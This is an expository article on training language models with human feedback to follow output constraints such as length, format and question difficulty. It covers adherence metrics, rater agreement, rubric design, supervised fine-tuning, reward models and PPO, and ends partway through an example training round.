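# Human feedback as a training signal for constraint adherence in fine-tuned language models, and its limits

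## Output constraints, fine-tuning and human feedback

People often ask language models for text that meets constraints, such as a maximum length, a layout or a reading level. A model can write fluent, accurate text and still violate them. Fine-tuning with human feedback is one of the main ways to improve adherence. People judge the model's outputs, and training then makes the kinds of output they rated highly more likely.

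Writing reading-comprehension questions by hand for many passages takes a lot of time, which is the reason *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives for automating the work. Suppose a teacher has a one-page passage on eel migration and a model that a publisher has fine-tuned to write such questions. The teacher asks for a hard multiple-choice question with four options, lettered A to D, in at most 60 words. The model returns "Where do European eels lay their eggs?" The question itself is fine, since it is on topic and the passage answers it in the opening line. But it is an easy short-answer question, so the teacher can't use it.

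### Constraints for programs and constraints for judges

An output constraint is an explicit condition in a request that the output must meet. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test requests) for long conversations, distinguishes constraints, which limit how the model generates its output, from the task, which is what the model has to do. The distinction is not sharp. If a teacher requests multiple-choice questions about a passage, it makes sense to count "multiple-choice" as a constraint because the same passage supports other types of question and the teacher can check the type separately, though it could also be seen as part of the task. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader definition that includes restrictions on content, so "Chinese" counts as a constraint in a request for five Chinese films.

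For training, the most important thing about a constraint is how compliance is checked. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built their benchmark, IFEval, entirely from verifiable constraints, which a simple program can check, such as "write 450 to 500 words". They contrasted these with requests like "write with a funny tone", where the standard is unclear. Such requests are judged constraints, because a person or a trained model has to assess them. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) use the same two terms in *LIFT*, and *RECAST* (2025) uses "rule-based" and "model-based" for much the same distinction.

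The teacher's request contains both kinds:

- Length is verifiable. A program counts the words. ("About 60 words" would need someone to choose a tolerance first.)
- Format is verifiable too, with some care. A program can look for four lettered options, but Zhou and colleagues give the case of a model that ended an email with the required phrase and put it in bold, which a naive text match would mark as a failure.
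- Task type is mixed. Software can detect four options, but it takes a reader to see whether exactly one of them is right, or whether the question calls for an inference instead of a lookup.
- Difficulty is judged. The same question may be hard for a ten-year-old and trivial for an adult, so the teacher has to say hard for whom, and then someone has to assess it.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model uses its weights, a very large set of adjustable values, to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the weights on an enormous body of text so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model learns grammar, facts and the format of exam questions this way, but it is not directly trained to do what a request asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow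 instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

A model can nearly ignore the word "hard" in a long request for a hard question and lose very little predictive accuracy, because the passage and the conventions of questions provide most of the information needed to predict the next token. If easy questions outnumber hard ones in the training text, an easy question is also the more likely continuation.

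Fine-tuning continues adjusting the weights on a much smaller, chosen set of examples or judgements. It mostly shifts which of the things a model can already write come out in response to a given request. This doesn't guarantee adherence to a constraint, which the model can learn only if the training signal depends on that constraint. For example, if the publisher's training set pairs passages with questions but never records which questions were hard, the model learns to write the publisher's average question.

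Developers now tend to use the term post-training. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) lists the methods as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example outputs; fine-tuning on human preferences; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the output and supplies the reward.

### Ratings, comparisons and corrections

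A rating is a score for a single output, say 2 out of 7 for the eel question. It can cover the whole output or one property at a time. *Bridging the Gap* (2023) describes the second option as multi-aspect feedback. Separate scores for difficulty and question type give a training procedure much more information about constraints than one overall score.

In a comparison, the teacher picks the better of two outputs for the same request, and the outputs and their label form a preference pair. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that comparisons leave out how much better the chosen output was, and why. This missing information matters when the request includes constraints. If the request is for a hard multiple-choice question, for example, an easy multiple-choice question and a hard short-answer question each break a constraint that the other keeps,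 and the label records only which one the teacher disliked less.

A teacher can correct a question by rewriting it, for example by adding answer options and changing it so that answering it requires two separate paragraphs of the passage. The correction gives the model an example of what the teacher wanted, whereas a low score only indicates that the original fell short. The corrected version and the original also form a preference pair. Teachers can write a comment instead ("too easy, and I asked for multiple choice"). According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), people take about three times as long to write such feedback as to state a preference, and little research had yet worked out how to train on it.

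Scoring responses one at a time and scoring them in pairs are not interchangeable forms of feedback. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators did both, and their scores were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons, probably because annotators attend to different qualities when they see two outputs together.

Whatever the form, the path from output to changed weights is roughly this:

1. The model writes one or more outputs for a request that contains constraints.
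2. A person judges them with the request in view.
3. The training software converts the judgement into a direction: make this output (or the corrected text) more probable, make that one less probable.
4. The software works out, for every weight, which small change would push in that direction, and applies all the changes together.
5. The slightly altered model writes new outputs, and the cycle can start again.

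An easy mistake in step 2 is to show the person only the question and not the request, which leaves them unable to judge whether the model respected "hard". Step 4 is the source of both the method's appeal and its risk, because all requests share the same weights. A judgement about eels can therefore improve or worsen what the model writes about volcanoes.

People can't judge every output in a long training run. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write example outputs and rank the model's own, then trained a reward model to predict those rankings. In the last stage of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores the outputs instead of people. In the current recipes that Lambert describes, the scorer may also be another language model. Writers use "feedback" for all of these signals and for a program's checks, so any claim about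 what feedback achieved has to include where the feedback came from.

### Adherence per constraint and per request

Constraint adherence is how often, or how closely, outputs meet the constraints in their requests. There are two common ways to count it. Take $m$ requests with $n$ constraints each, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the output for request $i$ meets constraint $j$, and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{per-constraint adherence} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{per-request adherence} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}.$$

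The sum gives credit for each constraint the output meets, while the product gives credit only when the output meets all of them. The eel question keeps to the word limit but fails on difficulty, type and lettered options, so it scores 25% under the sum and zero under the product, which is the score that matters to the teacher.

The gap between how often a model meets each constraint and how often it meets all of them grows quickly with the number of constraints. If a model meets each of five constraints 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all five in $0.9^5$, or about 59%, of outputs. To meet all five 90% of the time, it would need to meet each one about 98% of the time.

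*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with program-checked constraints. On average, the models fully satisfied 33.4% of requests that had a single constraint, 20.5% of those that had two and 12.5% of those that had three, while the share of individual constraints they met stayed between 33% and 40%. These constraints are deliberately awkward, such as placing a keyword at an exact word position. Frontier models score near the ceiling on the older IFEval, but the best model in this test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fully satisfied only 48.4% of requests. The models did better on constraints that require judgment, such as tone or audience, which were mostly assessed by AI judges. They met 90.6% of individual items, but with nearly seven items per request, the rates for satisfying a whole request were 53% to 77%.

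Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested the assumption of independence on 15 models with up to 12 program-checked constraints at a time. The correlation between failures on two constraints averaged only 0.067, where 0 means no relation. The exceptions were mostly pairs that depend on the same feature of the output. For example, one wrong sentence count breaks every constraint that involves counting sentences. The eel question has the same problem, because making it short-answer also removes the lettered options.

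The product rule's accuracy depends on how the individual success rates are measured, though. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) predicted how often a model would follow every instruction in a request by multiplying its success rates on the individual instructions. For ten instructions, the prediction was off by 34 percentage points on average when each rate was measured alone, but by only 2 when it was measured with the other nine instructions present. In their coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, kept to a line-length limit 97% of the time when that was the only style rule and 2% of the time when there were five others. So a model that follows each of five constraints 90% of the time in isolation may follow all five together much less often than the 59% the product rule predicts.

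Multiplying the success rates for individual constraints makes sense for one model at a time, but with averages pooled across models it can instead underestimate how often all the constraints are met. Vasileva's models met each of eight constraints about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, whereas multiplying the rates predicts less than 0.1%. Most of that difference probably comes from averaging over very unequal models. GPT-5.5 satisfied 64% of all the requests in full and Kimi K2.6 only 7%, and the strong models account for nearly all the cases where every constraint was met.

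### Adherence is not quality

The eel question is good but not the type requested, and there is direct evidence that this happens often. Ma, Flor and Wang (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, prompted GPT-4o for multiple-choice questions that each required a particular type of inference, such as linking two statements in the text or filling a gap from general knowledge. Three experts in reading assessment judged 93.8% of the 357 resulting questions good enough to use with pupils, but only 42.6% matched the requested type. In the best of the four prompting set-ups, about a third of the questions asked for facts that the passage stated outright.

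A rater asked only whether each question is good would approve nearly all of those 357, and a model trained on those approvals would learn almost nothing about question type. Harada and colleagues found the same separation between quality and constraint adherence in code, without using human judgement. As they added style rules, the share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed roughly steady, while the share that also followed every rule fell sharply.

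A model can also satisfy a format constraint while failing the task, for example by writing four nonsense options lettered A to D. A training reward that checks only the constraints can pull a model away from the task, and Goldstein and colleagues designed their benchmark with this risk in mind. They put most of the score on the body of the document, including constraints on what each section has to cover, so an output with flawless formatting and no real content scores close to zero.

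### What fine-tuning has to beat

Stating the constraint clearly in the prompt can greatly improve adherence without changing the model's weights. *DIAL* (2026) reports IFEval results for five models. Outputs satisfied the instructions by chance about 10% of the time when the prompt omitted them, and between 62% and 83% of the time when the prompt included them. Adding a trained adapter (a small set of extra weights) on top of the prompt gained another 1 to 8 points, though this was on types of instruction that the adapter's training had covered. For difficulty, *From Model to Classroom* (2025) found that language models could assign levels to reading questions that matched the difficulty people perceived, though labelling a question is easier than writing one at a specified difficulty.

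Letting a model reason at length before it answers also helps. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, this raised the share of requests that Qwen3.5 27B fully satisfied from 22.3% to 37.6%, but made responses several times as long.

Another option is to sample several outputs and keep the best. If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, at least one of five succeeds 67% of the time. Real gains are smaller. Vasileva gave three models five attempts per request and saw per-request success rise by at most 22 to 24 points, against the 51 to 54 that independent attempts would have produced. The models tended to repeat the same failure on every attempt. (A prompt that told models to plan first made no consistent difference, and a second pass to check and revise added between 0 and 12 points.)

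A teacher whose model leans towards easy questions can therefore expect five samples to contain mostly easy questions. A program can pick the best sample when the criteria are length and lettered options, but judging difficulty requires a person or a trained judge every time anyone uses the model. Fine-tuning moves that judging into training. It is worth doing if the model then writes hard questions on the first attempt more often than a careful prompt and a few retries would.

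## Defining a constraint and collecting judgements of it

A publisher's raters have to mean the same thing by "hard" before it can train a model on their judgements. Two teachers may disagree about the eel question because one is judging the passage and the other the question, or because one teaches ten-year-olds and the other adults. A written definition might resolve these disagreements, but collecting more judgements won't.

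### Text difficulty and question difficulty

Language teachers usually give the difficulty of a text as a CEFR level, one of six levels from A1 (beginner) to C2 in a European standard. The levels describe what learners can do, so "a B1 passage" is short for a passage that a B1 learner can follow. Assigning a level takes judgement, and the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models* (Ahlers, Brunsmann and Schilling, 2025) used a collection of learners' essays in which some levels came from the writer's score on a language test, with 79 points counted as B2 and 80 as C1. One of the paper's accuracy measures therefore counts a neighbouring level as correct. *Investigating level descriptors and their impact on validity* (Grocott, Moe and Verhelst, 2024) points out that the CEFR was not designed with young learners in mind, which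 is a further problem for a teacher of ten-year-olds.

Readability formulas replace the judgement with counting. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which Kim, Li and colleagues (2025) use in *STAIR-AIG*, a tool for reviewing generated test questions, estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \text{words per sentence} + 11.8 \times \text{syllables per word} - 15.59.$$

A program can compute a question's Flesch-Kincaid grade, so "grade 6 or below" is a verifiable constraint. But the grade is a poor guide to how hard a question is. "Where do European eels lay their eggs?" has seven words and ten syllables, which puts it at about grade 4. "Why do eels stop eating?" scores about grade 0.5, but it is the harder question if a pupil has to combine two paragraphs to answer it.

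The difficulty of a question (test makers call it item difficulty) shows up in how people do on it. The simplest measure is the share of answerers who get it right, but that share also rises when the class is stronger. The Rasch model separates the two by giving each person an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}))}.$$

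Suppose the teacher rewrites the eel question and its difficulty is now 1. A pupil whose ability is also 1 has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For a pupil of ability 0 the chance is $1/(1+e^{1})$, or about 27%, and for a pupil of ability 2 it is about 73%. If the teacher's typical pupil has ability 0, the teacher can now define "hard" as a difficulty of about 1, meaning that a typical pupil has about a 27% chance of answering correctly.

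The basic model has two weaknesses. It gives a pupil of ability 0 a 5% chance on a question of difficulty 3, but anyone can get a four-option question right 25% of the time by guessing. It also assumes that every question separates strong pupils from weak ones equally well. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) contrasts "What is a capital of Georgia?", which is ambiguous (Atlanta or Tbilisi), with "Who founded Tbilisi?", which is simply hard, though the same share of people might get each one right. Extended versions of the model add a second number for each question, its discrimination, which is low when stronger answerers do little better than weaker ones. A publisher that looks only at success rates could end up training its model to write confusing questions.

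All of these estimates need people to answer the questions first. Trial data of this kind is a very good guide to difficulty. *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?* (Benton, 2020) reports that England's testing agency tries out each of its primary-school questions on around a thousand pupils, and that for one 2017 mathematics test the trial difficulties correlated 0.976 with those from the live exam. But trials and the review that follows can take months, and a publisher can't run one for every output of a model in training. For this reason, *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation* used question-answering programs in place of pupils, though the more traditional substitute is to ask an expert.

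### How well experts predict difficulty

Experts usually don't estimate the difficulty of exam questions well. Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, asked three professors to estimate what percentage of students had answered each of 112 true/false exam questions correctly. The professors knew the subject but had not taught the two courses the exams covered. They spent an average of 2 hours 15 minutes on the task, or a little over a minute per question. The rank correlations between their estimates and the actual success rates were −0.01, −0.01 and 0.21 on one exam, and 0.06, 0.24 and 0.22 on the other. The third professor skipped 22 questions for lack of specific knowledge, which may have helped. Guessing the average success rate for every question would have given smaller errors than any of the three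 professors made, though they hadn't been told that average.

Averaging the three professors' estimates didn't help either. The estimates were moderately correlated, so the professors probably misjudged some of the same questions in the same direction. Agreement among raters therefore doesn't guarantee that they are right about pupils.

Benton tested how well experts can say which of two questions is harder, which they may do better than estimating a percentage. The test used six GCSE mathematics papers (exams that pupils in England take at about 16) and results from more than 5,000 candidates per paper. The correlations between judged difficulty and average marks ranged from 0.26 to 0.57 in size. In most cases, the experts' comparisons were about as informative as the answers of one randomly chosen candidate. The answers of five candidates were almost certain to be more informative.

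Some older studies report correlations of around 0.8, but Benton argues that these overstate experts' skill. Correlations rise when a test's questions vary widely in difficulty, because anyone can see that single-digit addition is easier than algebra. When Benton calculated the typical prediction error instead, a study with a correlation of about 0.8 had an error of 19 percentage points, and one with a correlation of 0.18 had an error of 17.

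Experts seem to have particular trouble judging the difficulty of hard questions, which is where the publisher needs them. For all but five questions on a standard test, physics teaching assistants in *Exploring one aspect of pedagogical content knowledge of teaching assistants* (2020) predicted that between 45% and 65% of students would answer correctly. Their predictions were furthest off on the questions that students found hardest. A panel in *Relationships between Bloom's taxonomy, judges' estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties* labelled medical exam questions easy, medium or difficult, and its labels matched the results for 54% of the questions. The panel labelled 16 questions difficult, but the results put only one question in that category.

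Training experts improves their judgements a little. In *The impact of repeated item development training*, medical teachers' predictions of item difficulty agreed with actual difficulty in more subjects after repeated training than before, but the overall correlation was still only 0.144.

The best result for human judges comes from Norway's national English tests. Grocott and colleagues gave ten raters written descriptions of what pupils can do at each of five levels, in seven categories such as vocabulary and connecting information from different parts of a text. The raters matched 80 questions to these descriptions, making 5,600 judgements, which correlated strongly with the scores of about 46,000 pupils. I don't think this shows that experts can judge difficulty, because the tests cover a wide range of ability, which raises correlations, and the test developers had written the descriptions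 partly by studying which questions ended up at which level. But the second point also suggests a method. Researchers could use real results to find out what hard questions have in common, write it down, and ask raters to look for those features instead of guessing percentages.

AI judges have also been poor at rating difficulty. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, had language models label reading and writing questions from a college admission test. GPT-4.1 recognized 43% of the hard questions. The newer and more capable GPT-5.4 labeled only 5% of them hard and 57% easy, possibly because they were easy for the model. A model's answers can indicate difficulty better than its ratings do. When Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, asked a model to score the difficulty of generated questions, its scores correlated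 0.089 with how often a set of other models got them wrong. Counting how often the model's own repeated answers missed the answer key raised the correlation to 0.415. Both correlations are with difficulty for models, not for ten-year-olds.

If a publisher trains a model on teachers' unaided labels of "hard", the model will mostly learn to write questions that look hard to teachers. The publisher would probably do better to have raters judge visible features, such as how many sentences a pupil must combine, and to have even a few pupils answer a sample of the questions as a check.

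### Definitions and borderline cases

Task type is easier to define, because the evidence is on the page. A publisher might start with "an inference question is one whose answer no single sentence of the passage states." Raters will apply this to clear cases in the same way and then get stuck on others, so the guide also needs rulings on cases like these:

- The passage says that eels "cease feeding" and the question asks when they stop eating. This is not inference, because a paraphrase still states the answer.
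- The answer is in one sentence, but the pupil has to work out that "they" means the eels in the sentence before. This is not inference if the pronoun is the only obstacle.
- A pupil could answer from general knowledge without reading the passage. This fails, since an inference has to use at least one fact from the text.
- The question calls for an inference, but two of the four options are defensible. It passes on type and fails on a separate criterion, "exactly one correct answer".

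Another publisher could reasonably rule the other way on the pronoun. The ruling settles the dispute only because everyone then applies it. The last case is a little different because it stops raters from using the type label to penalize another fault.

Two raters can build the guide by labelling the same 50 outputs separately, discussing every disagreement, and adding a ruling and an example for each. They then label 50 new outputs, since agreement on the old ones would mostly reflect memory. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* describes a similar loop in traditional test development, where a panel of subject experts reviews each new question and sends it back for revision until they accept it, before any pupils try it.

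Results can also reveal bad definitions. In the Norwegian study, some individual categories did not correspond to pupils' results in the expected order, and Grocott and colleagues suggest revising the descriptions of those categories.

### Formats for a judgement

Once raters share a definition, the publisher has to decide what they should record.

| Format | What it tells the trainer | What it costs | What it hides |
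|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail per constraint | Which constraints the output broke | One decision, and one definition, per constraint | How far off the output was, and in which direction |
| Scale | Roughly how far off it was | Example outputs for each point, so that raters use the scale alike | Which fault lowered the score, if one scale covers several |
| Comparison | Which of two outputs is better | Reading two outputs for one judgement | Whether either output meets the constraint |
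| Edited output | A text that does meet the constraint | Skilled writing time | Which of the edits the constraint required |
| Written critique | Why the output failed, and often how to fix it | Writing time, plus some way to turn prose into a training signal | Whether the rater checked the constraints they didn't mention |

A pass-or-fail label for difficulty discards information the rater already has. If the teacher asked for a medium question, "fail" could mean the question was too easy or too hard, and these call for opposite changes to the model. A three-way label (too easy, right, too hard) records the difference and takes almost no more effort.

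Kim and colleagues' review tool shows how a scale can merge different faults. An expert in critical thinking reviewed 24 generated questions on a three-point scale, where a 2 meant that a question needed revision for clarity, relevance or difficulty. A trainer who sees only the score can't tell which of the three needs revision. The expert also wrote comments and edits, which resolve the ambiguity but take longer. Four language models reviewed the same questions and were mostly more lenient than the expert. One of them, o3-mini, gave the multiple-choice questions an average of 2.82 for overall quality, against the expert's 2.22.

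Comparisons have some appeal for judging difficulty because raters don't need a shared idea of "hard" to say which of two questions is harder. AI judges may also benefit. *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) cites earlier work by Raina and Gales in which a model's judgements of reading questions were closer to people's when it compared two questions than when it scored one. But if the model being trained writes two easy questions, one is still judged harder, and training then makes that easy question more likely. Including a few questions of known difficulty would tie the comparisons to actual difficulty levels.

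No format is clearly best overall. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and concluded that it was unclear how to collect feedback efficiently and without bias. For a publisher who cares about specific constraints, I'd start by asking annotators to mark each constraint separately and edit a sample of the failures. A list of separate criteria like this is a rubric, which developers also use to produce rewards automatically.

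### What an overall preference leaves out

The option that takes the least work is to ask raters which question is better, without collecting separate marks for writing and difficulty. Suppose the teacher asks for a hard question, and a rater in effect gives up to 4 points for good writing and 1 point for the right level. A fluent easy question scores 4 and beats a clumsy hard one that scores 3, with 2 points for writing and 1 for level. Training on this preference pair then pushes the model towards writing the easy question when asked for a hard one.

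Whether real raters behave like this depends on how they weight different faults. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured these weights in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 outputs (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers) from four language models, along with the human-written reference texts. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each output contained each of ten types of error. A different group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

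Six of the ten error types had a measurable effect on the score. The other four each appeared in under 1% of outputs, so the lack of a measurable effect is weak evidence that they don't matter. Refusing to answer lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the source material lowered it much less, even though a wrong fact can make a summary useless. Annotators probably gave factual errors less weight because checking a fact takes work, while a refusal is obvious. They also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale) than about refusals (0.94).

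Judging difficulty also takes work, so I expect overall scores to underweight it in the same way. This study can't confirm that, because its only category for explicit conditions in the request was formatting, which also covered length.

Separate marks don't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an output that the model had written for a different request. These outputs were off topic but no more likely than others to contain false statements or contradict themselves. Annotators still marked them down for both, probably because a bad first impression affected their other judgements. In a second experiment with 1,500 outputs, the researchers instructed the models to sound more or less assertive. Measured against the researchers' own careful labels, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the more assertive outputs.

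Neither assertive tone nor complex language significantly affected the marks for formatting. Raters may be harder to mislead about constraints they can check directly in the text. A publisher could also reduce the influence of one mark on another by having different people judge type and difficulty.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) comes closer to the teacher's problem. Students answered generated test questions and also rated them. Questions that more students got right tended to receive higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.48. Questions that better separated strong students from weak ones tended to receive slightly lower ratings (−0.24), even though a test is meant to separate them. Some of the low-rated questions were probably hard because they were ambiguous, so the students may have been partly right. Still, training a model on ratings like these would reward it for writing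 easier questions, even when a user asks for hard ones.

### Agreement and disagreement between raters

Suppose two teachers label 100 generated questions easy, medium or hard, and give the same label to 70. Some of that agreement is luck. If each teacher uses the three levels equally often, they would agree on a third of the questions even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance:

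$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.55.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these teachers are a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The same 70% agreement can give a much lower kappa if the labels are unbalanced. If the model produces mostly easy questions and both teachers label 80% of them easy, 10% medium and 10% hard, chance agreement is $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 66\%$ and kappa falls to about 0.12, which means the teachers agree that most questions are easy but barely agree on which ones aren't.

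Plain kappa also counts every disagreement equally. For ordered levels, Wang and colleagues use a weighted version that penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the levels, so confusing easy with hard counts four times as much as confusing easy with medium. In the first example, weighted kappa is about 0.78 if all 30 disagreements are between neighbouring levels, but 0.10 if they are all between easy and hard, in which case the teachers probably have different definitions of the levels.

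The effect of rater disagreement on training depends on its cause. Random mistakes weaken the signal without biasing it. If raters mislabel 15% of questions at random when judging whether each one is "hard", they apply the label to 85% of the truly hard questions and 15% of the others. The difference between the two groups shrinks from 100 percentage points to 70, and the publisher needs roughly twice as many labels to compensate. Differences in definition do more damage. If one rater counts long questions as hard and another counts inference questions, the model is rewarded for both and may learn to write long questions because length is easier to produce.

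The remedy should follow the cause, which means looking at the disputed outputs before doing anything else:

- **Clarify the guide** if the disputes cluster, for example on paraphrased answers. More raters would only reproduce the same split.
- **Add raters** if the disputes are scattered and individual raters are mostly right. Three raters who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, give a correct majority about 90% of the time. This fails when raters share a bias, as the professors' averaged estimates showed.
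- **Keep the disagreement** if both sides are right, for example because they teach different age groups. A majority vote would then produce a label that is wrong for one of the groups.

When raters disagree because they had different audiences in mind, the publisher should store each label with the audience that rater had in mind, and include that audience in the training request. When the audience is the same and the question is borderline, the publisher can record that seven of ten raters called it hard instead of just labelling it "hard". The trainer can then give the example less weight or leave it out.

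## Training on corrections, ratings and comparisons

Suppose the publisher's teachers have corrected some generated questions, marked others pass or fail on each constraint, and compared others in pairs. Training can update a model's weights using all three kinds of judgement, but each needs its own objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. In the formulas below, $x$ is the request, including the passage and the constraints, $y$ is an output, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces $y$ given $x$.

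### Imitating corrected and approved questions

Say the teacher rewrites the eel question as "Why do eels store fat before they leave the river?" and adds four options. A pupil now has to combine a paragraph on feeding with one on the length of the journey. SFT makes the model more likely to write this text by lowering the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

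where $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the text's $T$ tokens and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so unexpected tokens count most. If the model gave "Why" a probability of 0.05, because it usually opens with "Where" or "When", that token adds 3.0 to the loss. By the end of the sentence, "river" might have a probability of 0.9 and add only 0.1. The main effect of the update is to make "Why" a likelier opening for this request.

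Nothing in that one example connects "Why" to the word "hard". If every corrected question in the training set is hard, the model can learn to write harder questions whatever the request says. The publisher also needs examples that pair a request for an easy question with an easy question, ideally about the same passages. *LearnLM* (2024), which describes how Google trained its Gemini models to tutor, reports that the developers began each training conversation with an instruction that specifically described the teaching behaviour in it. Vaguer instructions were counterproductive, because the model learned to ignore instructions that didn't help it predict the reply. It could also learn to ignore "hard" if teachers apply the label inconsistently.

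Teachers can mark the model's attempts instead of rewriting them, and the publisher can train on those that pass. Teachers then have less writing to do, but if only 10% of the model's attempts at hard questions turn out hard, they have to judge about ten attempts for each training example, and the nine failures go unused. The model also trains only on questions it could already write, whereas a correction can show it something new.

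Control tokens allow the publisher to train on failed outputs too. The publisher labels every output with the level the teachers gave it, places a marker for that level in the request, and trains on all of them. The original eel question failed as a hard question but is a good example of an easy one. When someone later asks for a hard question, the software inserts the marker for "hard". Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, tested a version of this idea in pretraining. Automatic scorers, not people, rated how well internet text fitted human preferences, and the model learned to imitate the text conditioned on those scores. This gave better alignment and more robustness to adversarial prompts than the other objectives tested. Those tests weren't about difficulty, though, and any faults in the teachers' labels carry over to the markers.

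The SFT loss is also an imperfect guide to when to stop training. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 requests paired with outputs that contractors wrote. After one pass through the data, the model was already getting worse at predicting contractors' outputs it hadn't seen, but people's ratings of its own outputs kept improving with more passes. They trained for 16 passes and chose the final version by its reward model score. A publisher should likewise choose between versions by having teachers check new questions from each version for adherence.

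### Fitting a reward model

In SFT, the training text has to be worth imitating. The outputs in a comparison don't, since one of two bad questions can still be better than the other. To train on comparisons through RLHF, the publisher first fits a reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$, which takes a request and an output and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned language model by replacing its last layer, which normally produces token probabilities, with one that produces a score.

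The Bradley-Terry model links those scores to people's choices. If $y_w$ is the output the teacher chose and $y_l$ the one the teacher rejected, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". This is the same curve as in the Rasch model, with two scores in place of ability and difficulty. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that the teacher prefers the higher-scoring question. To fit the weights $\phi$, the software lowers

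$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, and $K$ is the number of outputs a person ranked for each request. With only two outputs per request, the fraction in front is 1. If the reward model scores the teacher's choice 1 point higher than the other output, its loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the choice 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the update moves the two scores towards the teacher's order.

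Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 requests. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairs and is much faster than making 36 separate comparisons, but the pairs aren't independent. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all requests together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from one request together prevented this. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they were trained on 72% of the time, about as often as two contractors agreed with each other, and the choices of other contractors 70% of the time.

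The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every output's score wouldn't change it. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean "meets the constraints". If the publisher needs scores with a fixed meaning, it can fit the reward model to ratings. In the LearnLM project, raters labelled outputs by how closely they followed the teaching instruction, and the reward model learned from those labels, which ties its score to adherence rather than overall appeal.

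### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

The usual algorithm for training against a reward model is proximal policy optimization (PPO), where "policy" means the language model in training. Ouyang and colleagues raised the objective

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

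The first average is over requests $x$ and outputs $y$ that the current model writes for them. The starting model, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, stays fixed, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it. In the last term, $z$ is a piece of text from the pretraining data $D_{\text{pre}}$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to predicting that text. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because training on reward alone made the model worse at some standard language tests. The term is optional and disappears when $\gamma$ is 0.

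One round on the eel passage goes like this:

1. The model writes a question for the request.
2. The reward model scores it, say at 1.5.
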